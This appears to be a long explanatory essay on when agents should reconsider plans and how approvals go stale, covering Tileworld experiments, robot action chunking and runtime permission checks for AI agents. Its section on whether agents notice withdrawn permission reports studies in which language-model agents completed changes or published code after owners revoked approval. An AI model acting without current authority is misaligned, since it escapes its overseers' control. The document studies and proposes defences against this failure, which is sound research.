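Altner proposes that people should reconsider if and only if new information would have changed the assessment behind their original decision. If the young man has chosen to fight and his mother's health then gets much worse, he should think again, because knowing this at the start could have changed his decision. Another pang of guilt about leaving her is not a reason to reconsider if he took his feelings for her into account when he decided.

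The yard robot's dark patch meets Altner's condition. If the robot had seen the patch at 9:00, it would have kept the drain model and tested the route against it, so it should reconsider the plan at 9:05. The car that couldn't approve another half-second of coasting had learned nothing new about its brakes, so it had no such reason to doubt its current plan.

An agent can reconsider a plan without choosing afresh. Luca Ferrero's test, as Altner describes it, is whether the agent would reach the same decision if it deliberated now. Altner objects that when the reasons leave a choice open, a person might decide differently each time. Rerunning the yard robot's approval test avoids this problem, because a plan can pass even if another plan is better or would also pass.

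These arguments support an agent that won't reopen a settled question without new grounds. Under each of Bratman's restriction, the conditions on resolute choice and Altner's proposal, that support ends once the agent has clear evidence that an assumption behind the plan has failed. Bratman's conjecture about machines is more permissive, since an engineer could build in a rule that ignores some such evidence if the rule did more good than harm overall.

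David Gauthier's defence of keeping plans has a similar gap. According to Altner, Gauthier counts a course of action as confirmed if the agent can expect to do better by continuing it than it would have expected to do if it had never adopted it. Suppose the robot has already made one delivery, worth 10, and a newly discovered danger lowers the expected value of the rest of its route to −4. Continuing gives an expected total of 6, compared with 0 if the robot had never set out, so by that wording the plan is still confirmed, even though stopping now would leave the robot with the full 10.

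## How often should an agent reconsider a plan it is carrying out?

In Bratman's account, when people reconsider a plan depends mostly on habit, but a planning program needs an explicit rule. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) designed one in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. The agent ignores most new options that conflict with its plan and uses a quick check to pick out the few that deserve a closer look.

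Two parts of the program produce new options. One finds ways to do what the agent already intends, such as going to the library or the bookshop for a book it plans to read. The other produces options when the surroundings change. A filter then compares each option with the existing plan. If the two are compatible, the agent deliberates, weighing the option against any competitors. If they conflict, the agent drops the option unless it meets a condition that the designer has listed in a filter override. In that case, the agent weighs the option against the part of the plan it conflicts with, and may still keep the plan.

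Suppose the yard robot passes a free charging point on its way to the gate. Stopping there would make the parcel late, so the filter rejects that option. But if the designer has listed a battery level below 10% as an override condition and the battery is at 8%, the robot compares charging with delivering on time.

The filter has to be quick too, so it might only check whether two activities overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that such a filter may be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the plan, or "clogged" and block some that don't.

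### Why a quick check has to be wrong sometimes

The override must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent could just deliberate about everything. Cariani points out that the override also can't predict the outcome of deliberation perfectly. If the agent always ended up choosing the options that the override let through, it could adopt them without deliberating. So if deliberation is needed at all, the override will sometimes raise a false alarm by letting through an option that the agent then rejects.

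The override can also miss options that the agent would have chosen if it had considered them. Even then, ignoring them may have been right, because deliberation takes time. Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that sets out to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube because it expects the old one to have burnt out.

| What Rosie finds | What Rosie does | Was it worthwhile? |
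|---|---|---|
| The contrast is at zero | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the small gain doesn't cover the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it anyway | No, the plan stays the same |
| A spare tube, worse than the new one | Ignores it | Yes |
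| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to compare | Ignores it | No, a quick comparison would have paid |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but comparing would hold up important work | Ignores it | Yes |

Bratman and colleagues call Rosie cautious when it reconsiders its plan and bold when it doesn't. Adjusting the override to prevent needless reconsideration makes Rosie more likely to miss a better option, and vice versa. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever it might save one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If two tubes hardly differ, Rosie should ignore the spare, even though it will occasionally be the better one. The designer therefore needs to set the override differently for different kinds of news.

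### Tileworld and its vanishing holes

In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid on which researchers could test such agents. As Cariani describes it, the agent pushes tiles into holes to score points, while obstacles block its way and new holes keep appearing. The override compares only points. If a new hole is worth more than the current target by a set margin, the agent deliberates, and it may then estimate the value of each hole h as

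$$LV(h) = \frac{\text{score}(h)}{\text{dist}(a,h) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} 2\,\text{dist}(h,t_i)}$$

where a is the agent and t₁ to t_n are the tiles needed to fill the hole. The 2 allows for a trip from the hole to each tile and back. Suppose the current target is worth 60 points, is 10 steps away and needs two tiles, which lie 4 and 6 steps from it. Its value is 60/(10 + 8 + 12), or 2 points per step. A new hole worth 90 points may pass the override, but if filling it takes 60 steps, it is worth only 1.5 points per step and the agent keeps its plan.

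Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version of Tileworld to find out how often an agent should replan. It has no tiles, so the agent scores just by reaching a hole. Holes appear at random and vanish after a while, whether or not the agent has reached them. Simari and Parsons used the same simplification in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, and explain that the agent always knows where the holes are and plans a complete route to one hole at a time.

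Kinny and Georgeff varied how far the world's clock advances during each step the agent takes, and how long the agent needs to make a plan. They compared a cautious agent that replanned after every step, one that replanned after every four steps, and a bold one that replanned only at the end of its route. To see why planning time matters, take a hole 12 steps away. The cautious agent makes 12 plans on the way, the middle one makes three and the bold one makes one. The time each agent takes to arrive, measured in steps, is then:

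| Time to make a plan | Replans every step | Replans every four steps | Replans at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 step | 24 | 15 | 13 |
| None | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the experiments, the bold agent scored best when planning was slow. Its advantage shrank as planning took less time and as the world changed faster. In a fast-changing world, the target often vanishes while the agent is on its way. If the hole in the example vanishes after three steps, the bold agent walks another nine steps to an empty square.

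Kinny and Georgeff then had the bold agent replan early only if its target disappeared. This agent beat the more cautious ones at every setting, because it made an extra plan only when the old one had become pointless. Replanning whenever a new hole appeared was usually worse than ignoring change, since most new holes weren't worth a detour and the agent still had to make a new plan for each one.

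These results support the philosophers who think an agent should keep its plan until an assumption behind it fails. However, mistakes in Tileworld only lower a score, and the agent learns at once, without having to check, that its target has gone. The yard robot has to check for problems, and it can't tell from a dark patch whether the drain is open.

### Pollack repeats the experiment

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack tested commitment again in a richer Tileworld. She thought the original gave agents too little to deliberate about, so she added fuel that runs out, stockpiles to build, and extra points for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination.

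The most committed agent had a higher average score than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant at rates from 3 to 50 on the experiment's scale, but not at the slowest rate, 1, or the fastest, 60. In the slowest world, agents had time to deal with most options, and their scores varied widely because they could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

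The advantage of commitment therefore rose and then fell. Pollack attributes the rise to the agent having more options and less time to consider each, which makes it more useful to ignore some. She attributes the fall to missed opportunities, which matter more to an agent that can complete only a small share of its tasks. She also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment made no difference.

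### An agent that decides when to reconsider

The best policy depends on how fast the world changes, which a designer may not know in advance. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, therefore built an agent that decides while it is running whether to reconsider. In the simplified Tileworld, it carries on if

$$\text{distance to target} < \frac{\text{average distance to a square on the grid}}{\text{estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated}}$$

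Suppose the average distance is 10 steps. If one new hole has probably appeared, the agent continues towards any target less than 10 steps away. If four have probably appeared, it continues only if the target is less than 2.5 steps away. The researchers give the agent the rate at which holes appear, and it uses this rate to estimate the number of new holes without looking at them.

Schut and Wooldridge compared an adaptive agent with a bold and a cautious one on a grid 20 squares wide, in 25 runs of 15,000 steps per setting. When planning took no time, the adaptive agent scored best at every rate of change. The bold agent beat the cautious one up to a rate of about 28 world steps per agent step and lost to it beyond that. When making a plan took four steps, the cautious agent's score fell most, and the adaptive agent scored only about as well as the bold one, though it moved far less.

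As planning got slower, the adaptive agent reconsidered sooner. Schut and Wooldridge's explanation is that more can change while the agent is planning. But slow planning is also a reason to plan less often, and their Tileworld rule has no term for planning time. This omission may be why the adaptive agent stopped outscoring the bold one.

An agent could avoid the whole question by working out the best move for every possible situation in advance. It would then only have to look up its present situation. Simari and Parsons calculate that an n × n grid has

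$$n^2 \cdot 2^{n^2}$$

situations, since the agent can be on any square and each square may or may not contain a hole. That is about a million for a 4 × 4 grid, 839 million for 5 × 5 and more than 10¹⁶ for 7 × 7. They therefore used approximations, such as considering only the nearest few holes. These beat an agent of Schut and Wooldridge's type on a 7 × 7 grid but did worse on a 20 × 20 one. In large worlds, then, an agent that commits to a plan and sometimes reconsiders it can beat one that tries to approximate the best move everywhere.

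### Is a rival much better in one respect?

The rules tested in Tileworld are hard to transfer to other tasks. Cariani objects that replanning at fixed intervals ignores what has changed, and that comparing points works only in tasks where points are what matter. He also finds Schut and Wooldridge's formula somewhat arbitrary because it leaves out how many points each hole is worth. A designer could have the override compare the overall desirability of each option instead, but working that out takes most of the effort of deliberating.

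Cariani proposes comparing options one respect at a time, using only the respects that the agent can assess almost for free. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one such respect i,

$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_i$$

where d_i scores an option in that respect and τ_i is a threshold for that respect alone. In Tileworld, the agent might reconsider if a new hole is worth at least 4 more points than its target or is at least 5 steps nearer. The alternative has to answer the same question as the option it would replace. A new hole therefore competes with the current target but not with the agent's plan to refuel later.

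The rule can miss an option that is moderately better in several respects. Suppose the target is worth 5 points and is 6 steps away, and a new hole worth 8 points appears 2 steps away. The agent ignores the new hole because it is only 3 points better and 4 steps nearer, even though it offers 4 points per step and the target offers less than 1. A designer could make the rule also compare points per step, and Cariani suggests a similar addition for an agent that needs to reach a certain total. But each addition takes computation, and enough of them would turn the check back into deliberation.

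The yard robot can easily assess whether the ground ahead looks clear. If the designer includes this in the scoring, the dark patch lowers the score of the 9:00 route, stopping scores better in that respect, and the robot reconsiders. The robot can't easily assess whether the drain is open, so that can't trigger the override. Cariani thinks this is right, because an agent that worked out complicated facts just to decide whether to reconsider would gain little from having a plan. The proposal is untested. He says it urgently needs comparing with the alternatives in simulation, and he doesn't explain how to choose the thresholds.

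### Robots that move in batches

Many current robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction into movements. Running such a model takes time. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the first new action usually arrived 0.1 to 0.4 s after the request. The model therefore produces a batch of actions, often called a chunk, from each set of pictures. No separate test approves the chunk, but it raises the same problem as an approved plan, because the robot is acting on old pictures.

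While the model computes the next batch of actions, the robot can wait or continue with the current one. Li and colleagues compared the two using a robot arm picking a red cube off a conveyor belt. One of their models, which also received information about recent motion, succeeded in 20% of trials when it carried out ten actions at a time and waited between batches. When the robot kept moving instead, the same model succeeded in 60–70% of trials at every batch length tested. Waiting was worse because the belt kept moving the cube while the robot stood still. Each setting had only about 20 trials, but the difference is large.

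Continuing has its own drawback, since the new batch is already out of date when it arrives. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT-VLA*, measured the effect in two sets of simulated tasks. Kinetix involves fast movements such as throwing, catching and balancing, and LIBERO involves handling objects by sight. These are the success rates without any correction for delay:

| Delay, in control steps | Kinetix | LIBERO, π0.5 model | LIBERO, GR00T N1.7 model |
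|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.1% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 87.8% | 84.8% |
| 3 | 58.7% | 76.3% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 60.0% | 51.2% |

In Kinetix, a longer delay also meant that the controller replanned less often, so the results combine the effects of both. LIBERO is a cleaner test of delay because each model carried out the same number of actions per batch at every delay, five for π0.5 and eight for GR00T. At 30 steps per second, a common rate for robot arms, a four-step delay lasts 0.13 s. A person would hardly notice that delay, but it can cut a model's success rate by a third or more.

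### How many actions before looking again?

Carrying out fewer actions from each batch before replanning gives the robot more recent information, but it doesn't always help. *PACE* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 on 50 simulated two-armed tasks, with 900 attempts at each. The model always predicted 50 actions at a time. It succeeded in 48.8% of attempts when the robot carried out 5 of them before replanning, 57.8% with 25 and 53.4% with all 50. Results varied widely between tasks. When the task was putting bottles away, success was 0.3% with 5 actions and 79.3% with 25. When it was clicking a bell, success peaked at about 6 actions, fell by nearly 40 points at around 25 and recovered at around 35.

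Li and colleagues found one reason frequent replanning can fail. A version of π0.5 they trained for 5,000 steps barely moved during the first few actions of each batch. If the robot replanned that early, it saw almost the same scene, predicted the same slow start and never reached the cube. This version did best with 15 actions per batch, succeeding in 67% of trials. A version trained for 1,000 steps did best with 5, at 71%. The best interval therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

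Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Switch*, compared predicted actions with human demonstrations and found that errors were concentrated where the robot switches from one part of a task to the next, for example from approaching an object to gripping it. These errors grew as the robot used longer batches of actions. With ordinary training, success on VLABench, a set of simulated tasks, fell from 32.2% with 10 actions per batch to 30.0% with 15 and 28.1% with 20. On a second set, RoboCasa, it fell from 65.0% to 64.2% and 60.8%. They trained a separate model for each length, so the decline partly reflects the difficulty of learning to predict further ahead.

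Their remedy is to train the model to predict when each switch will happen and use that prediction to generate the actions. This raised success with 20 actions to 33.0% on VLABench. Shifting the predicted switches by a single step lowered it to between 30% and 31%, so the exact timing matters. On a real robot picking up and placing objects, success over 50 trials under ordinary training was 36% with 5 actions per batch and 48% with 20. Under the new method, it was 66% with 20. The robot kept moving between batches in all three cases, but with 5 actions per batch it often ran out of actions before the next batch was ready. It spent 2.1 s of each successful trial without a new command, compared with 0.4 s with 20 actions.

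A robot can also carry out its old plan faster. When Li and colleagues raised the rate from 20 to 30 actions per second on their fastest belt, their best method succeeded in 14 of 15 trials, up from 2 of 15. The cube had less time to move away before the robot looked again.

### Letting the batch decide

No fixed number suits every task, so several recent methods choose how much of each batch to carry out. Adaptive Action Chunking computes 20 candidate batches from the same picture and generally replans sooner when they differ more. In the 50-task comparison by Nie and colleagues, it succeeded in 59.1% of attempts, slightly more than the best fixed number. In Li and colleagues' tests on the conveyor belt, it never beat the best fixed number, partly because computing the extra candidates doubled the wait for the first new action.

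Li and colleagues also argue that disagreement among the candidates is the wrong signal for when to look again. The candidates may differ because there are several equally good ways to grasp the cube, which another picture won't change. They may also all agree when the cube is about to move away. The same caution applies to an agent that consults several models of the world. Disagreement among the models can show that the agent is uncertain, but not that a fresh look would help, and agreement doesn't show that the plan is still good.

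PACE, Nie and colleagues' method, uses the speed of the predicted movement to decide when to replan. Robot arms tend to slow down as they grip, release or touch something, so PACE carries out the batch up to the first clear dip in speed and then replans. If there is no clear dip, it carries out the maximum number of actions allowed. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts, 6.4 points more than the best fixed number. On average it carried out about 24 actions before replanning, almost the same as the fixed 25, so most of the gain seems to come from replanning at better moments rather than more often.

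PACE's check also takes little compute. In a separate test on LIBERO, choosing where to stop took 0.06 ms, less than a two-thousandth of the time needed to run the model. But its advantage depends on the setting. When Yu and colleagues applied it to a π0.5 model that predicted only ten actions at a time, which left few places to stop, success rose from 24.6% to 25.4% on VLABench and from 60.4% to 64.2% on RoboCasa.

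PACE looks for dips only in the batch the robot is already following. During a long, smooth movement it doesn't check for changes in the surroundings, so if someone puts a hand in the way, the arm won't replan until the movement slows or the batch runs out. Kinny and Georgeff's agent, by contrast, replanned when its target vanished, wherever it was on its route. A robot working near people would need that kind of trigger as well.

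### Choosing with a newer picture

Zhu and colleagues' method, PACT-VLA, uses the pictures that arrive while the model is still computing. It generates several candidate batches of actions from the old picture, then chooses among them using a picture taken one control step before the robot switches to the new batch. To score a candidate, it mixes the actions with random noise and has the model predict the direction of the noise, given the newer picture. The closer the prediction is to the true direction, the better the candidate fits what the model would do in the present scene. On the hardware tested, generating and scoring four candidates took no more control steps than generating one.

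With a delay of four steps, this raised success on LIBERO from 60.0% to 63.5% for π0.5 and from 51.2% to 56.4% for GR00T. Success fell slightly with a delay of one step, where the "newer" picture is the one the model started from. The gain was larger on a real two-armed robot that toasted bread, loaded a dishwasher and poured coffee beans, with 50 trials of each task. A single batch succeeded in 60% of trials. Scoring four candidates with the old picture raised this to 64.7%, and scoring them with the newer one raised it to 82%, so most of the improvement came from the newer picture.

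Like Bewley's rule, PACT-VLA only compares options, and it always carries out the one with the best score. If the cup has moved and all four candidate batches reach for where it used to be, the robot will still follow one of them.

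## How can an agent tell that an approval has expired?

An agent can test an old approval by checking its age, whether anything has changed since, whether the facts that made the action safe still hold, or whether permission is still in force. These tests can give different results. Suppose the yard robot never sees a dark patch, but at 9:03 someone leans a bicycle against the far wall, and at 9:04 the customer cancels the order. At 9:05, the approval from 9:00 is still within a ten-minute time limit, and it passes a check that the route is clear. But it fails a check for any change because of the bicycle, and a check of permission because of the cancellation.

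A test of whether an approval still holds must also happen together with the action, so that nothing can change in between. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 realistic tasks for AI agents in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the agent reads something in one step, and a later step relies on it being unchanged.

### How long does an approval last?

A time limit is the simplest test because it needs only a clock, but many agents don't set a limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) covers harnesses, the programs that run a language model's tools and ask the user for permission. Four of the five harnesses it tested let a request for approval wait indefinitely, so an answer in the morning could trigger an action that the agent proposed the night before. The paper recommends that stopping the agent also withdraw its open requests, so that a late answer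 has no effect.

To find out how quickly approvals expire, Shraga and colleagues simulated five systems that adjust themselves as they run. They tested whether actions that were acceptable at first were still acceptable given the system's state eight steps later. The length of a step depends on the system. If a controller acts every quarter of a second, an approval that takes two seconds arrives eight steps late.

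Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had expired by then. To catch them, Shraga and colleagues estimate a validity horizon for each approval:

$$\text{validity horizon} = \frac{\text{distance to the safety limit}}{\text{average recent change per step}}$$

In the simulated sensor network, for example, the share of lost messages must not exceed 0.10. Suppose it is now 0.06 and has been changing by 0.005 a step on average. The distance to the limit is 0.04, so the horizon is eight steps. An approval that takes eight steps to arrive is still usable. If the average change doubles to 0.010, the horizon falls to four steps and the system uses its fallback.

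| Simulated system | Approvals expired after eight steps | Expired among those the rule let through |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor network | 24.0% | 0% |
| Cloud computing | 24.7% | 0% |
| Online marketplace | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| Object detection | 6.8% | 0% |
| Job dispatch | 3.4% | 0.6% |

A rule that rejected nearly every approval could also score well in the last column, so it matters how much the rejections lower the reward. Shraga and colleagues report this only for the sensor network, where their rule kept the average reward at −960, the same as with no expiry check. A fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200. Every approval in this comparison was eight steps old, so a fixed deadline had to accept all of them or none, however close each one was to the limit. Using only the distance to the limit also prevented expired approvals, but lowered the reward to −1,050. Using only the recent change barely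 affected the reward but caught almost no expired approvals, with 23.9% still expiring.

Even on average, an approval's age can be a poor guide to whether it has expired. Shraga and colleagues also counted every verdict that changed, including rejected actions that became acceptable. In the marketplace, the share of verdicts that had changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In the sensor network and the cloud system, it was already about 48% after one step and barely changed after that, so shortening the delay from eight steps to two would have made little difference.

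The horizon is an estimate because the average lags behind the latest change, which has a weight of only 10%. Suppose the share of lost messages jumps from 0.06 to 0.07 in one step. The average change rises from 0.005 to 0.0055, so the horizon is 0.03/0.0055, or five full steps. If the share keeps rising by 0.01 a step, it will exceed the limit on the fourth step.

As with the fading brakes, an agent can guarantee how long an approval will last only if it knows the maximum rate of change. If the share of lost messages could never change by more than 0.01 a step, an approval at 0.06 would be guaranteed to last four steps. *Self-triggered Control for Safety Critical Systems using Control Barrier Functions* (2019) uses bounds on a system's motion to calculate when its controller must next update a command. *Self-Triggered Control in Artificial Pancreas* (2024) calculates how long an insulin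 controller can keep a patient within safe limits using a single glucose reading. Both methods need a model of the system, which is unavailable for many systems that language models supervise.

Sometimes only part of a decision has expired. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In one task, the agent has to click a moving balloon. It picks the right spot, but the balloon moves before the click arrives. Updating the position from a newer picture just before the click raised success at the higher speeds from 0% to 100%, although the agent took exactly as long to respond. The decision to click the balloon was still right, and only the coordinates were out of date. In another task, a trading signal reverses while the agent is thinking. New coordinates don't help there, because the agent needs to take a different action.

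### Has anything changed that matters?

An agent can look at what has changed instead of the clock. Many databases make this easy by giving each record a version number that goes up with every edit. But a new version number doesn't show whether the edit matters. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, illustrate this with an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product when its refund limit is £100. While it waits to act, several things might change:

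| Change | Does the reason for the refund still hold? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Update the name and go ahead |
| The agent's limit falls to £90 | Yes | Go ahead |
| The product turns out not to be defective | No | Reconsider the case |
| The agent's limit falls to £50 | No | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | No | Block the refund |

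All five changes produce a new version number, but only three undermine the refund.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the difference on a real database with 16 kinds of operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Just before each operation took effect, another program changed something. For example, one operation puts a saved copy of data into use. That operation is unsafe if the copy has just failed validation, but still safe if someone has only updated the copy's audit record. The researchers compared checking for any change, checking the version number and checking the declared safety conditions.

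All three checks stopped every action that violated a declared condition. In the 1,600 trials where the change was harmless, the check for any change blocked every action, the version check blocked 80%, and the condition check blocked none. The version check's rate depends on the mix of changes in the experiment, because the other 20% affected only monitoring data and did not change the version number. A version check would block far fewer actions unnecessarily for an agent whose records rarely receive harmless edits.

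Checking conditions can be fast. Lyu and colleagues' program keeps an index of which conditions depend on which facts, so when a fact changes, it rechecks only the conditions affected. With 4,093 recorded facts, this took about 9 microseconds, while a full scan took 2.6 milliseconds.

For a plan with many steps, the relevant facts are those the remaining steps need. *Explainable Planning* (2017) describes a robot planner that lists the facts its plan's actions depend on and compares each update about the world with this list. The yard robot's list would include the connections between points on its route but not those elsewhere in the yard. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) narrows the list as the plan proceeds. Its method works backward from the goal, calculating what must be true before each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before the robot goes through the gate,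 the gate must be unlocked. One step earlier, the robot also needs a clear path to the gate. Once it is halfway across the yard, the list no longer includes the first half of the route, so a van that parks behind the robot doesn't matter. If something unexpected happens but the facts needed at some step still hold, the robot can continue from that step without replanning.

Some facts take effort to check. Boutilier (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, values a check at the probability that the fact has changed times the gain from finding out in advance. If a driver's route has a 10% chance of being blocked, and knowing this beforehand would save 30 minutes, the check is worth three minutes, so a one-minute phone call is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, the check is worth only 36 seconds. Boutilier adds that it may be better to wait before checking, since a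 traffic jam several hours ahead could clear before the driver gets there. His calculation assumes that the driver can still take another route after reaching the jam, but the yard robot may be unable to recover after running into a drain.

### What if the list leaves something out?

Checking conditions protects only against hazards the designer listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their conditions did not cover. In one, another program has started using a file that the agent is about to delete. In another, the approval for granting access has expired. The condition check missed all five in every trial.

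The two cruder checks, the version check and the check for any change, did better here. Both caught three of the five hazards, because those three altered the record the agent was about to edit. They missed the file still in use and the exhausted shared quota, because the relevant change was elsewhere in the database. In practice, the check for any change covers only the changes its designer chose to track.

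Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of an incomplete list by randomly leaving out links between an action and the one fact that made it unsafe. With 1% of the links missing, 0.95% of the unsafe actions went through. With 5% missing, 5.05% went through, and with 10% missing, 9.97% did. There was no safety margin, because whenever a link was missing, the action it should have stopped went through.

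They recommend that designers who are unsure which facts matter link the action to everything the agent read. If one of those facts changes and no specific condition covers it, the agent should replan or stop. This keeps some of the version check's protection against hazards the designer forgot, while allowing changes the designer has already classed as harmless. It doesn't protect against changes to something the agent never read, such as a quota.

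### Is permission still in force?

Permission needs a separate check, as the cancelled order shows. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 published security advisories in which three agent products had acted beyond an approval. In five, an approval remained usable after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did, for example because it ran an approved command with different settings.

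No test for expiry would have caught those 12, because no person had approved the action. The agent's software has to compare the action it is about to carry out with the exact action the person approved. The advisories don't show how common either failure is, since Santos-Grueiro selected them for this kind of fault and 13 of them concern one product.

Withdrawing permission is easier to handle when current permission is recorded separately from the approval. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The paper distinguishes the approval, which records a past decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to act on it. The new estimate ends the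 allowance, but the approval stays on file as a decision that was correct when the agent made it.

If the estimate then returned to $4,800, a check of the amount would allow the payment. But Bhadane and colleagues' system would require a new decision, because a relevant fact has changed since the old one. This is stricter than necessary when a van parks across the robot's route and then drives off, but a claim whose value has jumped and fallen back seems worth reviewing again.

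Some approvals should also end after one use. Under the design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent that has paid an approved invoice can't use the same approval to pay it again, even if it believes the first attempt failed. The approval also lapses if the company blocks the supplier before payment.

Checking facts and permission separately can go wrong when there are several approvals. In Santos-Grueiro's example, one manager approves a change to version 7 of a document. Someone edits the document, and a second manager approves the change to version 8 but then withdraws that approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and an approval of the current version finds the first manager's approval for one check and the second manager's for the other, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet every condition.

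The last check also has to happen together with the action. If the same service stores the permission and carries out the change, it can check and act in one operation. If two services do this, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that works once and soon expires. Withdrawing the permission may then take effect only when the reservation expires, which is a reason to keep it short. But a very short reservation can expire before legitimate work is finished. In one test with 16 programs working at once on separate records, 95.5% of actions finished with a reservation of 0.1 s, and 99.95% with 0.3 s.

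### Do agents notice that permission has gone?

Language models often don't notice that an approval has expired. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent then completed the task without authority.

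| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some requests. The first column partly reflects the study's design, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, it could have discovered the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol still acted without authority in 8 and Gemma in 13.

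Notices worked well for the three strongest models. They often couldn't help Qwen, which in 12 of its 15 failures had sent the change before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol consulted it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A successful result can hide the fact that an approval is no longer valid. In a separate test, agents were asked to fix a software bug and publish the new code, but the owner silently withdrew permission before they published. When the publishing service didn't check permission, the two Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol published in all 12 runs, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service did check, none of the 12 runs changed the live software. In 11 of them, the agent published to a test server instead, which its instructions allowed and for which it had separate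 permission. In the other, it stopped.

An agent whose action is refused also needs to know why. Zheng and colleagues told four small models that a check had blocked their action, in cases where trying again was never safe. When the researchers reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried again 48.2% of the time. Supplying an up-to-date copy reduced this to 26.6%. Also reporting that a required condition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the condition reduced it to 1.6%.

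### What should an approval record?

An agent can run these tests only if the approval comes with enough information to repeat them. Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval record the action and situation the agent checked, the time of the observations, a rule for expiry or rechecking, and a fallback. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also includes who may act, on what, and with which exact settings, and compares these with the action when it takes effect. Bhadane and colleagues store the value and version of every fact behind the decision, including the limits that applied at the time.

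For the yard robot's 9:00 approval, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | This robot carries this parcel along this route to the side gate |
| Facts checked | The route is acceptable if the yard is clear or has goods in it |
| Time of the facts | Camera picture from 8:59:40 |
| Permission | The customer's order, for one delivery, until cancelled |
| Recheck | Before each leg, after any relevant change, and whenever another model becomes plausible |
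| Expiry | 30 seconds after the latest picture that confirms the facts |
| Fallback | Stop at the next place on the route that has passed a check for stopping |

At 9:05 the robot could tell from the second row that nobody had tested the route against an open drain, and that the approval had expired unless a later picture had confirmed the facts. The 30-second limit is only an example, and a yard full of forklifts would need a shorter limit than an empty one.

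The software around a language model should record which version the model saw, because the model may copy the version number wrongly. Zheng and colleagues asked models to state the version they had seen, and one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals. A check that relied on its numbers let unsafe changes through in 14.7% of decisions. When the software recorded the version instead, no unsafe changes got through under the declared conditions.

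Software should do most of the rechecking. If people have to do every recheck, they may stop reading the requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* mentions a case in which a stream of harmless requests pushed people towards a setting that asks less often. A recheck needs a person only when the facts no longer support the approval or when the original decision was a matter of judgement.

Shraga and colleagues warn that a fallback such as doing nothing or holding the last command isn't safe just because it is the default. The yard robot's stopping place was clear at 8:59:40, but a van may have parked there since, so the record should include a time and a recheck rule for the stop as well as the route.

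## What do pilots, drones and spacecraft do when no new instruction arrives?

An airliner can't stop and wait when its radio fails, so aviation authorities have decided in advance what its pilots should do. Pilots flying under instrument rules follow a clearance, which is a controller's permission to fly a particular route at a particular height. Controllers revise clearances over the radio to keep aircraft apart, so a clearance is an approved plan that both sides expect to change. If the radio fails, the pilots are left with the last clearance they heard.

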